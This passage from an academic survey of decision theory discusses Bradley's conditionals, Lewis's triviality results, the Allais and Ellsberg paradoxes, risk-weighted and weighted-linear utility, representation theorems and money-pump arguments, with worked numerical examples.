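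The value of a chance might also not be proportional to its size. In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances*, Bradley (2015) argues that each further increase in the chance of a good thing may be worth less than the one before. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues that if two acts have the same two possible outcomes, we should still choose the one that gives the better outcome a higher chance. Together with some weak conditions on rational choice, this rule implies a version of the Principal Principle, but not Linearity.

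Even with Chance Neutrality, the derivation recovers the formula but not every lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent ranks a lottery for every probability between 0 and 1. To do the same, Jeffrey's agent would have to give a probability above 0 to each corresponding proposition about the chance of Cardiff, which is impossible because there are uncountably many and they are mutually incompatible. The agent can still rank a lottery for every fraction between 0 and 1, which is enough to measure utilities as precisely as we like.

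### Lewis's triviality results

Adams's Thesis conflicts with the usual way of modelling propositions, as Lewis showed in 1976. His argument can be illustrated with a fair die. The probability of a six given an even number is 1/3, so by Adams's Thesis "if the die lands even, it lands six" should also have probability 1/3. But suppose the thesis still holds after we learn whether the die landed six. The conditional would then have probability 1 if it landed six and 0 if it didn't. By the ordinary laws of probability, its probability now must be 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 0 = 1/6, not 1/3. The same steps would make almost any conditional as probable as its "then" part.

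Bradley's *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* shows that a much weaker principle than Adams's Thesis leads to similar trouble. Suppose someone is certain that she won't be late but thinks the traffic may be heavy. She should then be certain that "if the traffic is heavy, I will be late" is false. But if the conditional is a set of possible worlds, it could presumably be true in a world where the traffic is light and she is on time. Suppose she divides her probability equally between that world and one where the traffic is heavy and she is on time. She is then certain that she won't be late and thinks heavy traffic 50% likely, but she also gives the conditional a probability of 50%. The only way to prevent this is to make the conditional false in every world where she isn't late. "If the traffic is heavy, I will be late" would then imply "I will be late", which is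 absurd.

Lewis gave up Adams's Thesis. Other philosophers, including Dorothy Edgington and Allan Gibbard, think the results show that conditionals don't state facts. Bradley objects that we argue about conditionals much as we argue about facts, and that we use them to infer facts, as when we infer B from A and "if A, then B". In his 2007 paper, he avoids the problem by applying the laws of probability only to beliefs in propositions without conditionals. He later offered a different model of what a proposition is.

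In this later model, a proposition is a set of sequences of worlds. The first world in a sequence is the actual one. Each of the others is the world that is actual under some supposition, such as that the traffic is heavy. "If the traffic is heavy, I will be late" is true in a sequence if she is late in the world for that supposition. Here is a small example with one supposition:

| Actual world | World if the traffic is heavy | Probability |
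|---|---|---|
| Heavy, late | Heavy, late | 0.4 |
| Heavy, on time | Heavy, on time | 0.1 |
| Light, on time | Heavy, late | 0.4 |
| Light, on time | Heavy, on time | 0.1 |

The conditional is true in two of the rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.8. This equals the probability that she is late given heavy traffic, 0.4/0.5. When traffic is light, the actual world doesn't settle whether the conditional is true.

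But sequences alone aren't enough. Suppose she learns that she won't be late, so she deletes the top row and scales up the others. The conditional now has a probability of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, although the probability that she is late given heavy traffic has fallen to 0. Bradley therefore needs the constraint that her opinions about the world under a supposition match what she would believe if she learned that the supposition was true. Once she is certain that she won't be late, she must give no probability to any sequence in which she is late if the traffic is heavy.

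This constraint applies to indicative conditionals, in which we suppose that something is in fact true. For subjunctive conditionals, which are about what would have happened, it may be reasonable to keep the 2/3. She can be certain that she was on time and still think she would probably have been late if the traffic had been heavy. In a well-known pair of examples from Adams, which Bradley mentions, "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is very probably true, but "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. Sequences can represent both kinds of conditional, with different constraints on how the worlds in them are related.

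The philosopher Alan Hajek doubts that there are enough facts to make all these conditionals true or false. In his example, if Sophie had gone to the parade, she might have seen Pedro dance, or she might have stood in the wrong place. Hajek concludes that it is false that she would have seen him. Bradley replies that, by the same reasoning, it is also false that she would not have seen him, although she would certainly have either seen him or not. He agrees that nothing in the actual world settles which, and says that this is why his theory uses sequences. However, his reply depends on inferring that one of the two conditionals is true from the fact that she would have either seen him or not. That inference is invalid in Lewis's theory of subjunctive conditionals. Bradley's better argument is that his model explains how we use conditionals, and he challenges critics to explain this equally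 well without the model.

### Joyce's objection to conditional desirability

Joyce disputes Bradley's formula Des(B given A) = Des(A and B) − Des(A). The formula implies that Des(A given A) is always 0, so nothing is good or bad on the supposition that it happens. This sounds wrong, since a painful operation is still unpleasant if we suppose it will happen. Joyce prefers to measure how good things would be overall under the supposition, and thinks we need this measure to choose between acts.

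In the earlier choice between birdwatching and surfing, suppose birdwatching is worth 8 with binoculars and 3 with a wetsuit, surfing is worth 10 with a wetsuit and 2 with binoculars, and the agent's friend is equally likely to bring either, whatever she does. Birdwatching is then worth 5.5 on average, and surfing 6. But given that she goes birdwatching, Bradley's formula gives binoculars a value of 2.5 and a wetsuit −2.5. Given that she goes surfing, it gives a wetsuit a value of 4 and binoculars −4. Each pair averages 0, so she can't use these values to choose between the two activities.

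Bradley replies that she doesn't need them for that. She can value birdwatching with binoculars, surfing with a wetsuit and so on from her present point of view, and then apply the weighting that he and Joyce both accept. This gives 5.5 and 6, as Joyce wants, without comparing what she would want under one supposition with what she would want under another. Bradley accepts that we can make such comparisons by subtracting desirabilities we already know. He objects only to using them to derive a theory's numbers.

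Joyce's measure is more useful for comparing acts because it has the same zero point for every act, whereas Bradley's measures from the desirability of the condition. But Bradley's measure is the right one for his formula for conditionals. "If it rains, it rains" is no news, so its desirability must be 0. Bradley's formula gives this result because Des(rain given rain) is 0. If we used the overall desirability of rain instead, the statement would be bad news for anyone who dislikes rain.

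Bradley also separates what someone wants under a supposition from her current attitude to a conditional. Seamus Bradley reports that he would prefer it to be true that if a bully confronted him, he would act bravely. But he predicts that if a bully did confront him, he would prefer to run.

### Plans

A plan often consists of conditionals, such as "if they offer me the job, I will accept, and if they don't, I will apply elsewhere". In *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, Huttegger and Rothfus (2021) ask whether an agent who chooses the most desirable plan will still want to follow it later. They call her dynamically consistent if the rest of her plan is always among the best options available when she reaches it.

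The answer depends on what "if" means. Logicians often use the material conditional, on which "if A, then B" means only "not A, or B". The plan about the job then says no more than "I get an offer and accept, or I get no offer and apply elsewhere". Suppose an applicant thinks an offer is 50% likely. She also thinks that she would probably lose her nerve and decline it, but would probably apply elsewhere if she didn't get one:

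| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Offer, accept | 0.1 | 10 |
| Offer, decline | 0.4 | 8 |
| No offer, apply elsewhere | 0.4 | 2 |
| No offer, give up | 0.1 | 0 |

Accepting is better than declining if she gets an offer, and applying elsewhere is better than giving up if she doesn't. But if the plans are read as material conditionals, the plan to accept or apply elsewhere has a desirability of (1 + 0.8)/0.5 = 3.6, and the plan to decline or give up has (3.2 + 0)/0.5 = 6.4. The worse plan ranks higher because learning that she will follow it would be good evidence that she will get an offer. When the letter arrives, she will no longer want to carry out that plan.

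Bradley's conditionals weight each branch by the probability of an offer or of no offer. The better plan is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and the worse one 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Huttegger and Rothfus prove that every branch of the best plan contains the best available continuation, using only the rule for adding conditionals and the axiom of preference for conditionals. If a branch contained a worse continuation, replacing it would give a better plan. They also prove a partial converse. If an agent prefers one conditional to another but ranks the corresponding conjunctions the other way round, some decision problem will make her reverse a preference between plans.

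Plans need indicative conditionals rather than subjunctive ones. Huttegger and Rothfus imagine an applicant to a prestigious law firm who has very low self-esteem. She thinks a job there would be worth accepting, but that if she received an offer, the best explanation would be that the firm was less prestigious than she had thought. She may want it to be true that she would accept if the firm were to offer her the job, and yet plan to decline if it does. Her plan is for what to do once she has learned about the offer, so it should take into account what she would learn from it.

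This result concerns agents who choose whatever is most desirable, as Jeffrey originally recommended. Causal theorists can still use it as a result about which plans are good news. Bradley suggests they could value a plan by averaging the causal expected utilities of the acts it might lead to, but he says this needs more work.

### Do the old demands return?

Jeffrey was pleased that his agent didn't have to imagine coins that control the weather. Conditionals let such gambles back in. Our mountaineer gives a clear sky a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of 10, and a storm a probability of 0.2 and a desirability of −20. Compare two propositions about a fair coin:

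- "The coin lands heads and the sky is clear, or it lands tails and there is a storm."
- "If the coin lands heads the sky is clear, and if it lands tails there is a storm."

Jeffrey's formula gives the "or" proposition a value of 2.5, the same as "clear or stormy". Bradley's formula gives the "if" proposition a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, the same as an even lottery. The difference comes from the use of sequences of worlds. When the coin lands heads, the "if" proposition is true only if the sky is clear and there is a storm in the world where the coin lands tails. If the coin toss and the weather in each world are independent, the probability that the coin lands heads and the proposition is true is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. The corresponding probability for tails is also 0.06, so clear sky and storm get equal weight.

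However, the mountaineer only has to consider a coincidence, to which she gives a 12% chance, and doesn't have to believe that the coin affects the weather. Such a coincidence is easier to imagine than a lottery that delivers sunshine.

Bradley's theory leaves out Savage's contradictory acts. "If it is cold, I drink lemonade in hot weather" can't be true if cold weather is possible, so it is a contradiction in Bradley's logic and the agent never ranks it. In the lemonade example, only the four coherent acts remain.

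But the 2007 theorem requires a very large set of prospects. The agent must rank "if A, then B" for every possible A and every B she ranks, provided the result isn't contradictory. There must be enough coin-like propositions that she doesn't care about, whichever prospects we compare. For any two prospects, another must be worth as much as both together, so no prospect is best or worst, and desirability has no upper or lower limit.

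The applicant's case shows that conditionals can settle probabilities when desirabilities are limited. If desirabilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, the probabilities would already be unique in Bolker's theory. But Bradley says that he could restrict this axiom to prospects within certain limits by using a more complicated measurement theorem.

The most demanding condition is the one Bradley calls mitigation. For any two propositions, there must be a further proposition that, if also true, would make the first exactly as good as the second. For example, something would have to make a nuclear war as good as a sunny afternoon. Joyce found a very similar assumption implausible in rival theories. Bradley admits that mitigation is a strong condition, but regards it as a technical aid that makes the theorem easier to prove without determining its content.

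It is also hard to judge whether the new axioms are requirements of reason. Seamus Bradley says he has no intuitions about many of the principles in the book, and points out that the sure-thing principle also looked sensible until people saw what it implied. Few people are likely to have intuitions about averaging conditionals, for example, because few have ever had to compare conditionals that contain other conditionals.

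Still, we need mitigation and the other conditions on the range of prospects only to prove the theorem. Someone who can't think of anything that would make up for a nuclear war can still use Bradley's formulas to decide whether to take the bus, though she can't use his theorem to show that her preferences commit her to those formulas.

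## How do the three theories handle the Allais and Ellsberg choices?

The sure-thing principle is hard to deny in the abstract, but Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg each found a pair of choices that violates it and that many thoughtful people make. Both wanted to show that such choices can be reasonable as well as common. Allais's example casts doubt on how expected utility theory combines probabilities with utilities, and Ellsberg's casts doubt on whether people have precise probabilities at all.

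### Allais's hundred tickets

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, use a version of Allais's example with 100 tickets, each equally likely to come up.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. They would rather have $2,400 for certain than risk getting nothing for the sake of an extra $100. They will probably get nothing from either L3 or L4, so they choose the one with the larger prize.

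No utility function fits both preferences. If an agent prefers L2 to L1, then

100u($2,400) > u($0) + 33u($2,500) + 66u($2,400)

and subtracting 66u($2,400) from both sides gives

34u($2,400) > u($0) + 33u($2,500)

If she prefers L3 to L4, then

67u($0) + 33u($2,500) > 34u($2,400) + 66u($0)

and subtracting 66u($0) from both sides gives the opposite result:

u($0) + 33u($2,500) > 34u($2,400)

This holds for any u, so it doesn't help to suppose that extra money matters less to her the more she has.

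Under the sure-thing principle, she should ignore tickets 35–100, because L1 and L2 pay the same on them, and so do L3 and L4. On the other tickets, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4, so she should choose either L1 and L3 or L2 and L4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom leads to the same conclusion without mentioning tickets. Let G be a gamble with a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and a 1/34 chance of nothing. L1 and L3 each give her a 34% chance of playing G, while L2 and L4 replace G with $2,400. In the remaining 66% of cases, she gets $2,400 in the first pair and nothing in the second. By independence, she should choose L1 and L3 if she prefers G to $2,400, and L2 and L4 if she prefers $2,400.

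Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, stress that Allais was attacking von Neumann and Morgenstern, and that he described his lotteries only by their probabilities. Savage added the tickets. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow were among the economists who made the choices that violate expected utility theory when Allais presented them in 1952. Savage made them too, but after setting out the tickets he changed one of his choices and felt he had corrected a mistake.

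Allais thought there was nothing to correct. He argued that certainty can be a reason to choose L2, and that raising the chance of getting nothing from 0 to 1% matters more than raising it from 66% to 67%.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent draws one ball.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
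| B1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| B3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer B1 to B2 and B4 to B3. B1 has a 1/3 chance of winning and B4 a 2/3 chance. B2's chance could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and B3's anything from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg attributed these preferences to a dislike of betting on unknown chances, which economists now call ambiguity aversion.

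These preferences also violate the sure-thing principle, because B1 and B2 pay the same on yellow, and so do B3 and B4. Savage's proof fails at the step where he uses bets to compare probabilities. By his definition, someone who prefers B1 to B2 finds red more probable than black, and someone who prefers B4 to B3 finds "black or yellow" more probable than "red or yellow". Adding yellow to both events has reversed their order, so no probability function fits her preferences. Bradley says these preferences violate P4 too, but P4 is about changing the size of the prize, which is always $100 here.

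An agent who makes Allais's choices can still give each ticket a probability of 1/100. Ellsberg's example is more damaging to Savage, who wanted to derive probabilities from preferences. It doesn't directly affect von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theory doesn't apply when the chances are unknown.

### What averaging allows

In Jeffrey's theory, the value of L1 depends on how good each result would be if the agent took L1. "I take L1 and get nothing" and "I take L3 and get nothing" are different propositions, and she may find one worse than the other.

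Suppose she values every result at its dollar amount, except that getting nothing after taking L1 is as bad for her as losing $1,000. Then

Des(L1) = 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.33 × 2,500 + 0.66 × 2,400 = 2,399

L2 is worth 2,400, L3 is worth 825 and L4 is worth 816, so she makes Allais's choices. She also satisfies averaging, since each lottery's value lies between the values of its best and worst results, or equals both when those are the same.

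Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Jeffrey's theory rules out Allais's choices if we assume that getting nothing is equally bad whichever lottery the person chose. People usually apply the theory with this assumption, but none of its axioms requires it. Jeffrey agreed with Savage that the choices were a mistake.

Savage could also treat "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a separate outcome. But the rectangular field assumption would then again require contradictory acts, such as one that yields "$2,400 for certain" on some tickets and nothing on others.

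### When are two outcomes different?

This freedom is a problem because we could excuse almost any choice by describing its outcomes finely enough. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under such a defence "no longer is zero the same as zero". Yet some redescriptions seem right. In an example from Amartya Sen, a guest takes the smaller of two slices of cake, but takes the middle one when the host adds a third, larger slice. She seems to have reversed her preference between the first two slices, but she has been consistent if she is just too polite to take the largest slice.

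In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposed that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Politeness seems a good enough reason in the cake case. In Allais's case, whether the two ways of getting nothing count as different outcomes depends on whether it is rational to mind it more after turning down a sure thing. Neither Savage's axioms nor Jeffrey's determine whether that is rational.

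Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss James Dreier's objection that someone who could have had a good reason for a choice may not have had it. Dreier proposes distinguishing outcomes only if the agent really prefers one to the other. Baccelli and Mongin think this is the better rule, but they doubt that we could apply it to Allais's choices by questioning the agent, because she might not recognise the theorist's descriptions.

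Jeffrey's theory makes Dreier's rule easier to apply, at least in principle, because the agent ranks the results as well as the lotteries. Suppose she says that getting nothing after taking L1 is only as bad as losing $200. L1 is then worth 2,407, and she should prefer it to L2. If she prefers L2, her preferences are inconsistent, even though the theory sets no limit on how much she may mind getting nothing.

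### Caring about what would have happened

Bradley and Stefánsson think that labelling an outcome "nothing, with regret" also requires explaining what there is to regret. Their agent ranks combinations of what happens and what would have happened otherwise. She thinks that taking a risk and getting nothing is worse if she would have been certain to win had she chosen differently. That applies when she gets nothing from L1, because L2 was certain to win, but not when she gets nothing from L3, because L4 could also have left her with nothing.

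These conditionals have to be subjunctive, because people regret not doing things they know they didn't do. Bradley derived Savage's formula using indicative conditionals, which make no difference to how good things are once the agent is sure that the "if" part is false, so they can't account for this regret.

The same idea explains why a fair toss can be worth more than either of its prizes, as it was for the parent with the sweets. In Bradley and Stefánsson's example, based on one that the economist Peter Diamond published in 1967, Ann and Bob have equal claims to the only available kidney. Many people think that if Bob gets the kidney, it is better that Ann would have got it had a coin landed the other way than that Bob would have got it regardless. They think the same when Ann gets it, so they would rather toss the coin than simply give the kidney to either patient.

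Bradley and Stefánsson use sequences of worlds to show that preferences like these can satisfy all of Bolker's axioms. To get back to expected utility, they prove, we would need two further assumptions:

- **Separability:** the value of what would happen in one state doesn't depend on what would happen in another.
- **Ethical actualism:** only what actually happens matters.

Samuelson came to defend the independence axiom on the usual ground that a lottery never delivers two of its prizes together. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this supports ethical actualism, which doesn't by itself imply separability.

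They also object that separability would make what happens in one state irrelevant to our beliefs about what happens in another. Suppose a prize is in exactly one of two boxes. If you learn that you would win by opening the left box, you can infer that you would lose by opening the right one. This is a good objection to separability as a general principle about conditionals. But Savage's agent has no opinions about conditionals, so the objection applies to his theory only after we translate his acts into Bradley's propositions.

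### Regret and disappointment

Regret is a less convincing explanation of Allais's choices than it first seems. Suppose ticket 1 comes up. Someone who took L1 would have won $2,400 with L2, and someone who took L3 would have won $2,400 with L4. If both see the ticket, they have the same missed prize to regret. Bradley and Stefánsson's agent must therefore care that she gave up a guarantee, not only $2,400.

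Baccelli and Mongin find the same problem in economic theories of regret. Under one such theory, an agent should choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. If we measure regret in dollars, her greatest possible regret is $2,400 with L1 or L3 and $100 with L2 or L4, so she should choose L2 over L1 and L4 over L3.

Disappointment works better, because it compares a prize with the other prizes in the same lottery. Getting nothing is more disappointing when the average prize is $2,409, as in L1, than when it is $825, as in L3. Suppose an agent values each prize at its dollar amount minus half of any shortfall below the lottery's average. The agent then makes Allais's choices, preferring L2 (worth 2,400) to L1 (about 2,394) and L3 (about 549) to L4 (about 547).

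But this agent violates the sure-thing principle if the outcomes are amounts of money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that a worked-out theory of these feelings can either explain Allais's choices or preserve the principle, but not both. This matters less to a follower of Jeffrey, whose theory has no sure-thing principle. The calculation averages the values of results such as "I take L1 and get nothing", as Jeffrey's formula requires. A theory of disappointment could therefore add limits on those values, which Jeffrey's axioms don't provide.

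Mongin and Baccelli have other objections to redescribing outcomes. If we write "nothing, with regret" in the table for L1, the sure-thing principle no longer applies to the two choices, so they don't violate it, but it doesn't help explain them either. Such redescriptions are also often incomplete. They include the disappointment of getting nothing with L1, for instance, but not that of getting $2,400 instead of $2,500. Mongin and Baccelli would rather keep the original outcomes and account for these feelings in how we evaluate those outcomes.

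Mongin and Baccelli also imagine running the lotteries in two stages. The agent has a 66% chance of immediately getting a fixed amount, $2,400 in L1 and nothing in L3. Otherwise she plays G. If she plays G and loses, they see no reason for her to be more disappointed in L1 than in L3, because "bygones are bygones". Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat the two-stage lotteries as the same prospects as the originals, so nobody can defend their theory by counting the disappointment in only one version. The argument is less effective against Bradley and Stefánsson, who aren't defending that theory and whose agent does care about what might have been.

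Bradley agrees that we shouldn't redescribe outcomes whenever it suits us. He thinks a redescription should rest on a general claim about what people care about, one that helps predict and explain their choices in many situations. One claim that passes this test is that people care how their income compares with their neighbours'. He is undecided about regret because it is hard to say how regret depends on the way we set up the decision. His earlier paper with Stefánsson was less cautious and relied on regret to explain the Allais choices.

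### Caring about chances

Bradley explains Ellsberg's choices by the diminishing value of chances, his idea that each increase in the chance of a good thing is worth less than the one before. To simplify, he supposes that the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow. The table gives the chance of winning $100 in each case.

| The 60 unknown balls | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
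| All black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| All yellow | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

Suppose the agent thinks the two cases equally likely and values a chance of winning at the square root of its probability, so that a 1/3 chance is worth 0.58 and a 2/3 chance 0.82. Then B1 is worth 0.58 and B2 0.41, while B4 is worth 0.82 and B3 0.79. She therefore makes Ellsberg's choices while maximising expected utility with ordinary probabilities. These choices no longer violate the sure-thing principle, because getting nothing after a 1/3 chance of winning is now a different outcome from getting nothing after no chance.

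Bradley keeps Savage's theory by giving up von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirement that a 1/3 chance of a prize be worth a third of the prize. Their axioms for lotteries can still hold, because we rank a higher chance of $100 above a lower one whether we value chances in proportion to their size or by their square roots. Which way we value them affects our choices only when we don't know the chances.

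Bradley's explanation can be tested with bets that lose $100 instead of winning it. Someone who just dislikes unknown chances should still prefer B1 to B2 and B4 to B3. But if each increase in the chance of a loss matters less than the one before, she should reverse both preferences. Bradley reports that the evidence is sparse. Some experiments find this reversal, while others find little attraction or aversion to unknown chances. He argues that valuing chances would also explain why people like to settle equal claims by lottery. If Ann and Bob each value a chance of the kidney at its square root, two even chances are worth 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 in total, while giving it to one of them outright is worth 1.

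Mongin and Baccelli prefer to describe each outcome by the money won and the chance there was of drawing that colour. If the agent draws a yellow ball from an urn with 60 yellow balls, B1 and B2 have the same outcome again: the agent wins nothing on a colour that had a 2/3 chance of being drawn. B3 and B4 also share an outcome, since both pay $100 on that colour, so Ellsberg's choices violate the sure-thing principle after all. Bradley replies that people care about the colours only because they affect the money. This seems right, since Savage wanted outcomes to include whatever matters to the agent.

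In their later paper, Baccelli and Mongin accept that redescription works much better for Ellsberg than for Allais. They develop the Ellsberg redescription using second-order expected utility theories. These calculate an expected utility for each possible urn, transform it with a curved function, and average the results over the urns. Bradley's square-root calculation has the same form, and he says his theory is formally a special case of one of these models. Supporters of the models usually interpret the curve as a dislike of ambiguity, while Bradley interprets it as the value of chances.

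### Is Jeffrey's theory the right yardstick?

Bradley argues that expected utility theory demands too much of a rational agent, because we have to add strong assumptions to Jeffrey's theory to recover it. Mongin and Baccelli accept the conclusion but reject Jeffrey's theory as the standard for judging expected utility theory. They object that calling states, outcomes and acts all propositions doesn't solve Savage's problems about how the three are related. They also think Bolker's theorem is too specialised. Savage's theorem has many variants, including some for finitely many states, but the finite versions of Bolker's theorem don't show how far the probabilities and desirabilities are unique. Bolker's agent also can't rank anything with probability 0, which is a problem in game theory.

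Bradley accepts many of these points. He agrees that an atomless algebra and complete preferences fit badly with a theory for people of limited abilities, and says this is partly why he later allows incomplete preferences.

Mongin and Baccelli prefer to compare expected utility theory with theories that change its rule for combining probabilities and utilities. These theories usually include expected utility as a special case, so the comparison shows exactly which preferences expected utility theory excludes.

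### Changing the rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory adds a risk function, r, to the agent's probabilities and utilities. As Neth's *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains, two agents with the same probabilities and utilities can then disagree about a gamble because they have different attitudes to risk. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. If utility is measured in dollars, L1 is worth

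r(0.99) × 2,400 + r(0.33) × 100

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p for every p between 0 and 1, the agent gives less weight to improvements she might not get.

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, defend a rival called weighted-linear utility theory. Each outcome has a weight, which is larger for worse outcomes. We multiply each outcome's probability by its weight and use the results to average the utilities:

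(p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + …) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

This is the same kind of quotient as Jeffrey's desirability, but with weighted probabilities. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports the sample weights that Williamson and Bottomley use, which give $x a weight of 1/(1 + ⁴√x). The next table applies both theories to Allais's lotteries, again measuring utility in dollars.

| Rule | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
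|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2,409 | 2,400 | 825 | 816 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p^1.2 | 2,398 | 2,400 | 661 | 658 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 2,363 | 2,400 | 272 | 277 |
| Weighted-linear, $0 has twice the weight of either prize | 2,385 | 2,400 | 494 | 492 |
| Weighted-linear, sample weights | 2,251 | 2,400 | 144 | 145 |

Both theories allow Allais's choices, but only for agents who are moderately averse to risk. A more cautious agent chooses L2 and L4, as the third and fifth rows show.

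Williamson and Bottomley's main objection to Buchak is that her theory violates an axiom called betweenness. If you are indifferent between two options, betweenness requires you to be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them. Suppose r(p) = p². An even chance of $100 or nothing is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, the same as $25 for certain. A coin toss between these two options gives you a 1/4 chance of $100, a 1/2 chance of $25 and a 1/4 chance of nothing. This is worth 0.5625 × 25 + 0.0625 × 75 = 18.75, so you would pay to avoid a coin toss between two options you find equally good.

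Weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness, which resembles Jeffrey's averaging axiom but applies to lotteries. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) notes that Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion also satisfies betweenness. An agent who counts shortfalls twice, like the one who violated Bolker's impartiality axiom, fits Gul's theory and would value Allais's lotteries as in the fourth row of the table.

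Williamson and Bottomley also want an agent's attitude to risk to depend on the stakes. With their sample weights, an even chance of $1 or nothing is worth a third of the prize, but an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth only a twelfth. Under Buchak's formula, both gambles are worth the same fraction of the prize's utility.

Buchak's theory also depends on how we describe outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that it applies only to Savage's grand world, where outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that it has difficulty allowing the usual choices there. For example, suppose an agent has r(p) = p^1.2, and the rest of her income next year could be anything within a range of $20,000, with every amount equally likely whichever ticket comes up. She would now prefer L1 to L2, because taking the $2,400 would no longer make her certain how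 well off she will be. Buchak has offered two replies, but Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) that an agent who departs from expected utility theory ranks acts in a way that doesn't match her own estimates of their value. He also argues that expected utility theory can capture the preferences Buchak wants to allow if we redescribe the outcomes. Buchak rejects both arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* and maintains that people who follow her rule are rational.

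These changes to the rule don't explain every example. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Buchak's formula never values a lottery above its best prize, so it can't explain why someone would toss a coin for the kidney. The same is true of weighted-linear utility, which is also an average. Neither theory allows Ellsberg's choices. When every bet has the same prize, both rank the bets by the probability of winning, so an agent who prefers B1 to B2 must also prefer B3 to B4. To allow her to prefer B4, we have to let her care about the chances themselves, as Bradley does, or give up the assumption that she has a single probability for each colour.

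## Do the theorems show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility?

Buchak and others defend rules for choice that expected utility theory rejects. A defender of expected utility can answer them with a representation theorem. The argument goes like this:

1. Rationality requires an agent's preferences to obey the axioms.
2. If her preferences obey the axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility, using one function for her beliefs and another for her desires.
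3. If we can represent her in this way, the two functions describe her actual beliefs and desires.
4. So rationality requires her to have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and to prefer whatever has the highest expected utility.

The theorem proves only the second line. The third often goes unstated.

### Which axioms does reason require?

Bradley borrows a distinction from the philosopher Patrick Suppes between axioms that express a requirement of reason and structural axioms, which only help the proof. Structural axioms usually require something to exist, and an agent could maximise expected utility without satisfying them. Suppes classed two of Savage's axioms, P5 and P6, as structural. P5 requires there to be two acts that the agent doesn't rank equally, and P6 requires her to be able to divide the states ever more finely. Joyce also counts completeness and the rectangular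 field assumption as structural.

Of Savage's axioms, Bradley considers only transitivity and the sure-thing principle clear candidates for principles of rational preference. He reads P3 as a rule for describing outcomes. P4 is plausible, but it concerns how beliefs should affect preferences, so it is awkward in an argument meant to derive the laws of rational belief from independent principles of preference.

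We can sort the other theories' axioms in roughly the same way:

| Theory | Candidates for requirements of reason | Needed mainly for the proof | Harder to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Transitivity, independence | Completeness, a lottery for every mixture | Continuity, reduction of compound lotteries |
| Savage | Transitivity, sure-thing principle | Completeness, an act for every assignment of outcomes to states, P5, P6 | P3, P4, P7 |
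| Bolker | Transitivity, averaging | Completeness, endlessly divisible propositions | Continuity, impartiality |
| Bradley (2007) | Transitivity, averaging, independence, preference for conditionals | Completeness, coin-like propositions, mitigation | Averaging conditionals |

So the first premise is false as it stands, since nobody is irrational for having no view about an impossible act. Jeffrey's weaker requirement, that an agent be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the axioms, is easier to defend. But it implies only that her preferences agree with those of some possible expected utility maximiser, and usually they will agree with those of many, who have different beliefs and desires from one another.

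### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose our traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that she holds a ticket to Amsterdam. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she will swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, and then swap that for one to Cardiff. Since she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, she will also pay a small amount, say £10, to swap back. She preferred each trade to keeping the ticket she had, but she ends up with her original ticket and £10 less, and a dealer could then repeat the trades.

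She can escape this pump if she foresees the whole series of trades. When she holds the Bangkok ticket, she knows that accepting Cardiff will lead her to pay for Amsterdam, so she is choosing between Bangkok and Amsterdam less £10. She prefers Bangkok, so she keeps that ticket. Johan Gustafsson has proposed pumps that also work on people who look ahead. Even without them, her preferences are a poor guide to choosing among the three tickets, since whichever she takes, she would rather have another.

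Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, think circular preferences can be reasonable. Suppose speed matters most when someone compares cars A and B, safety when she compares B and C, and beauty when she compares A and C. She might then find B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but A better than C. Broome replies that a fully described car can't become more or less desirable just because we compare it with a different one. If the comparison changes how she sees the car, the description should include that change.

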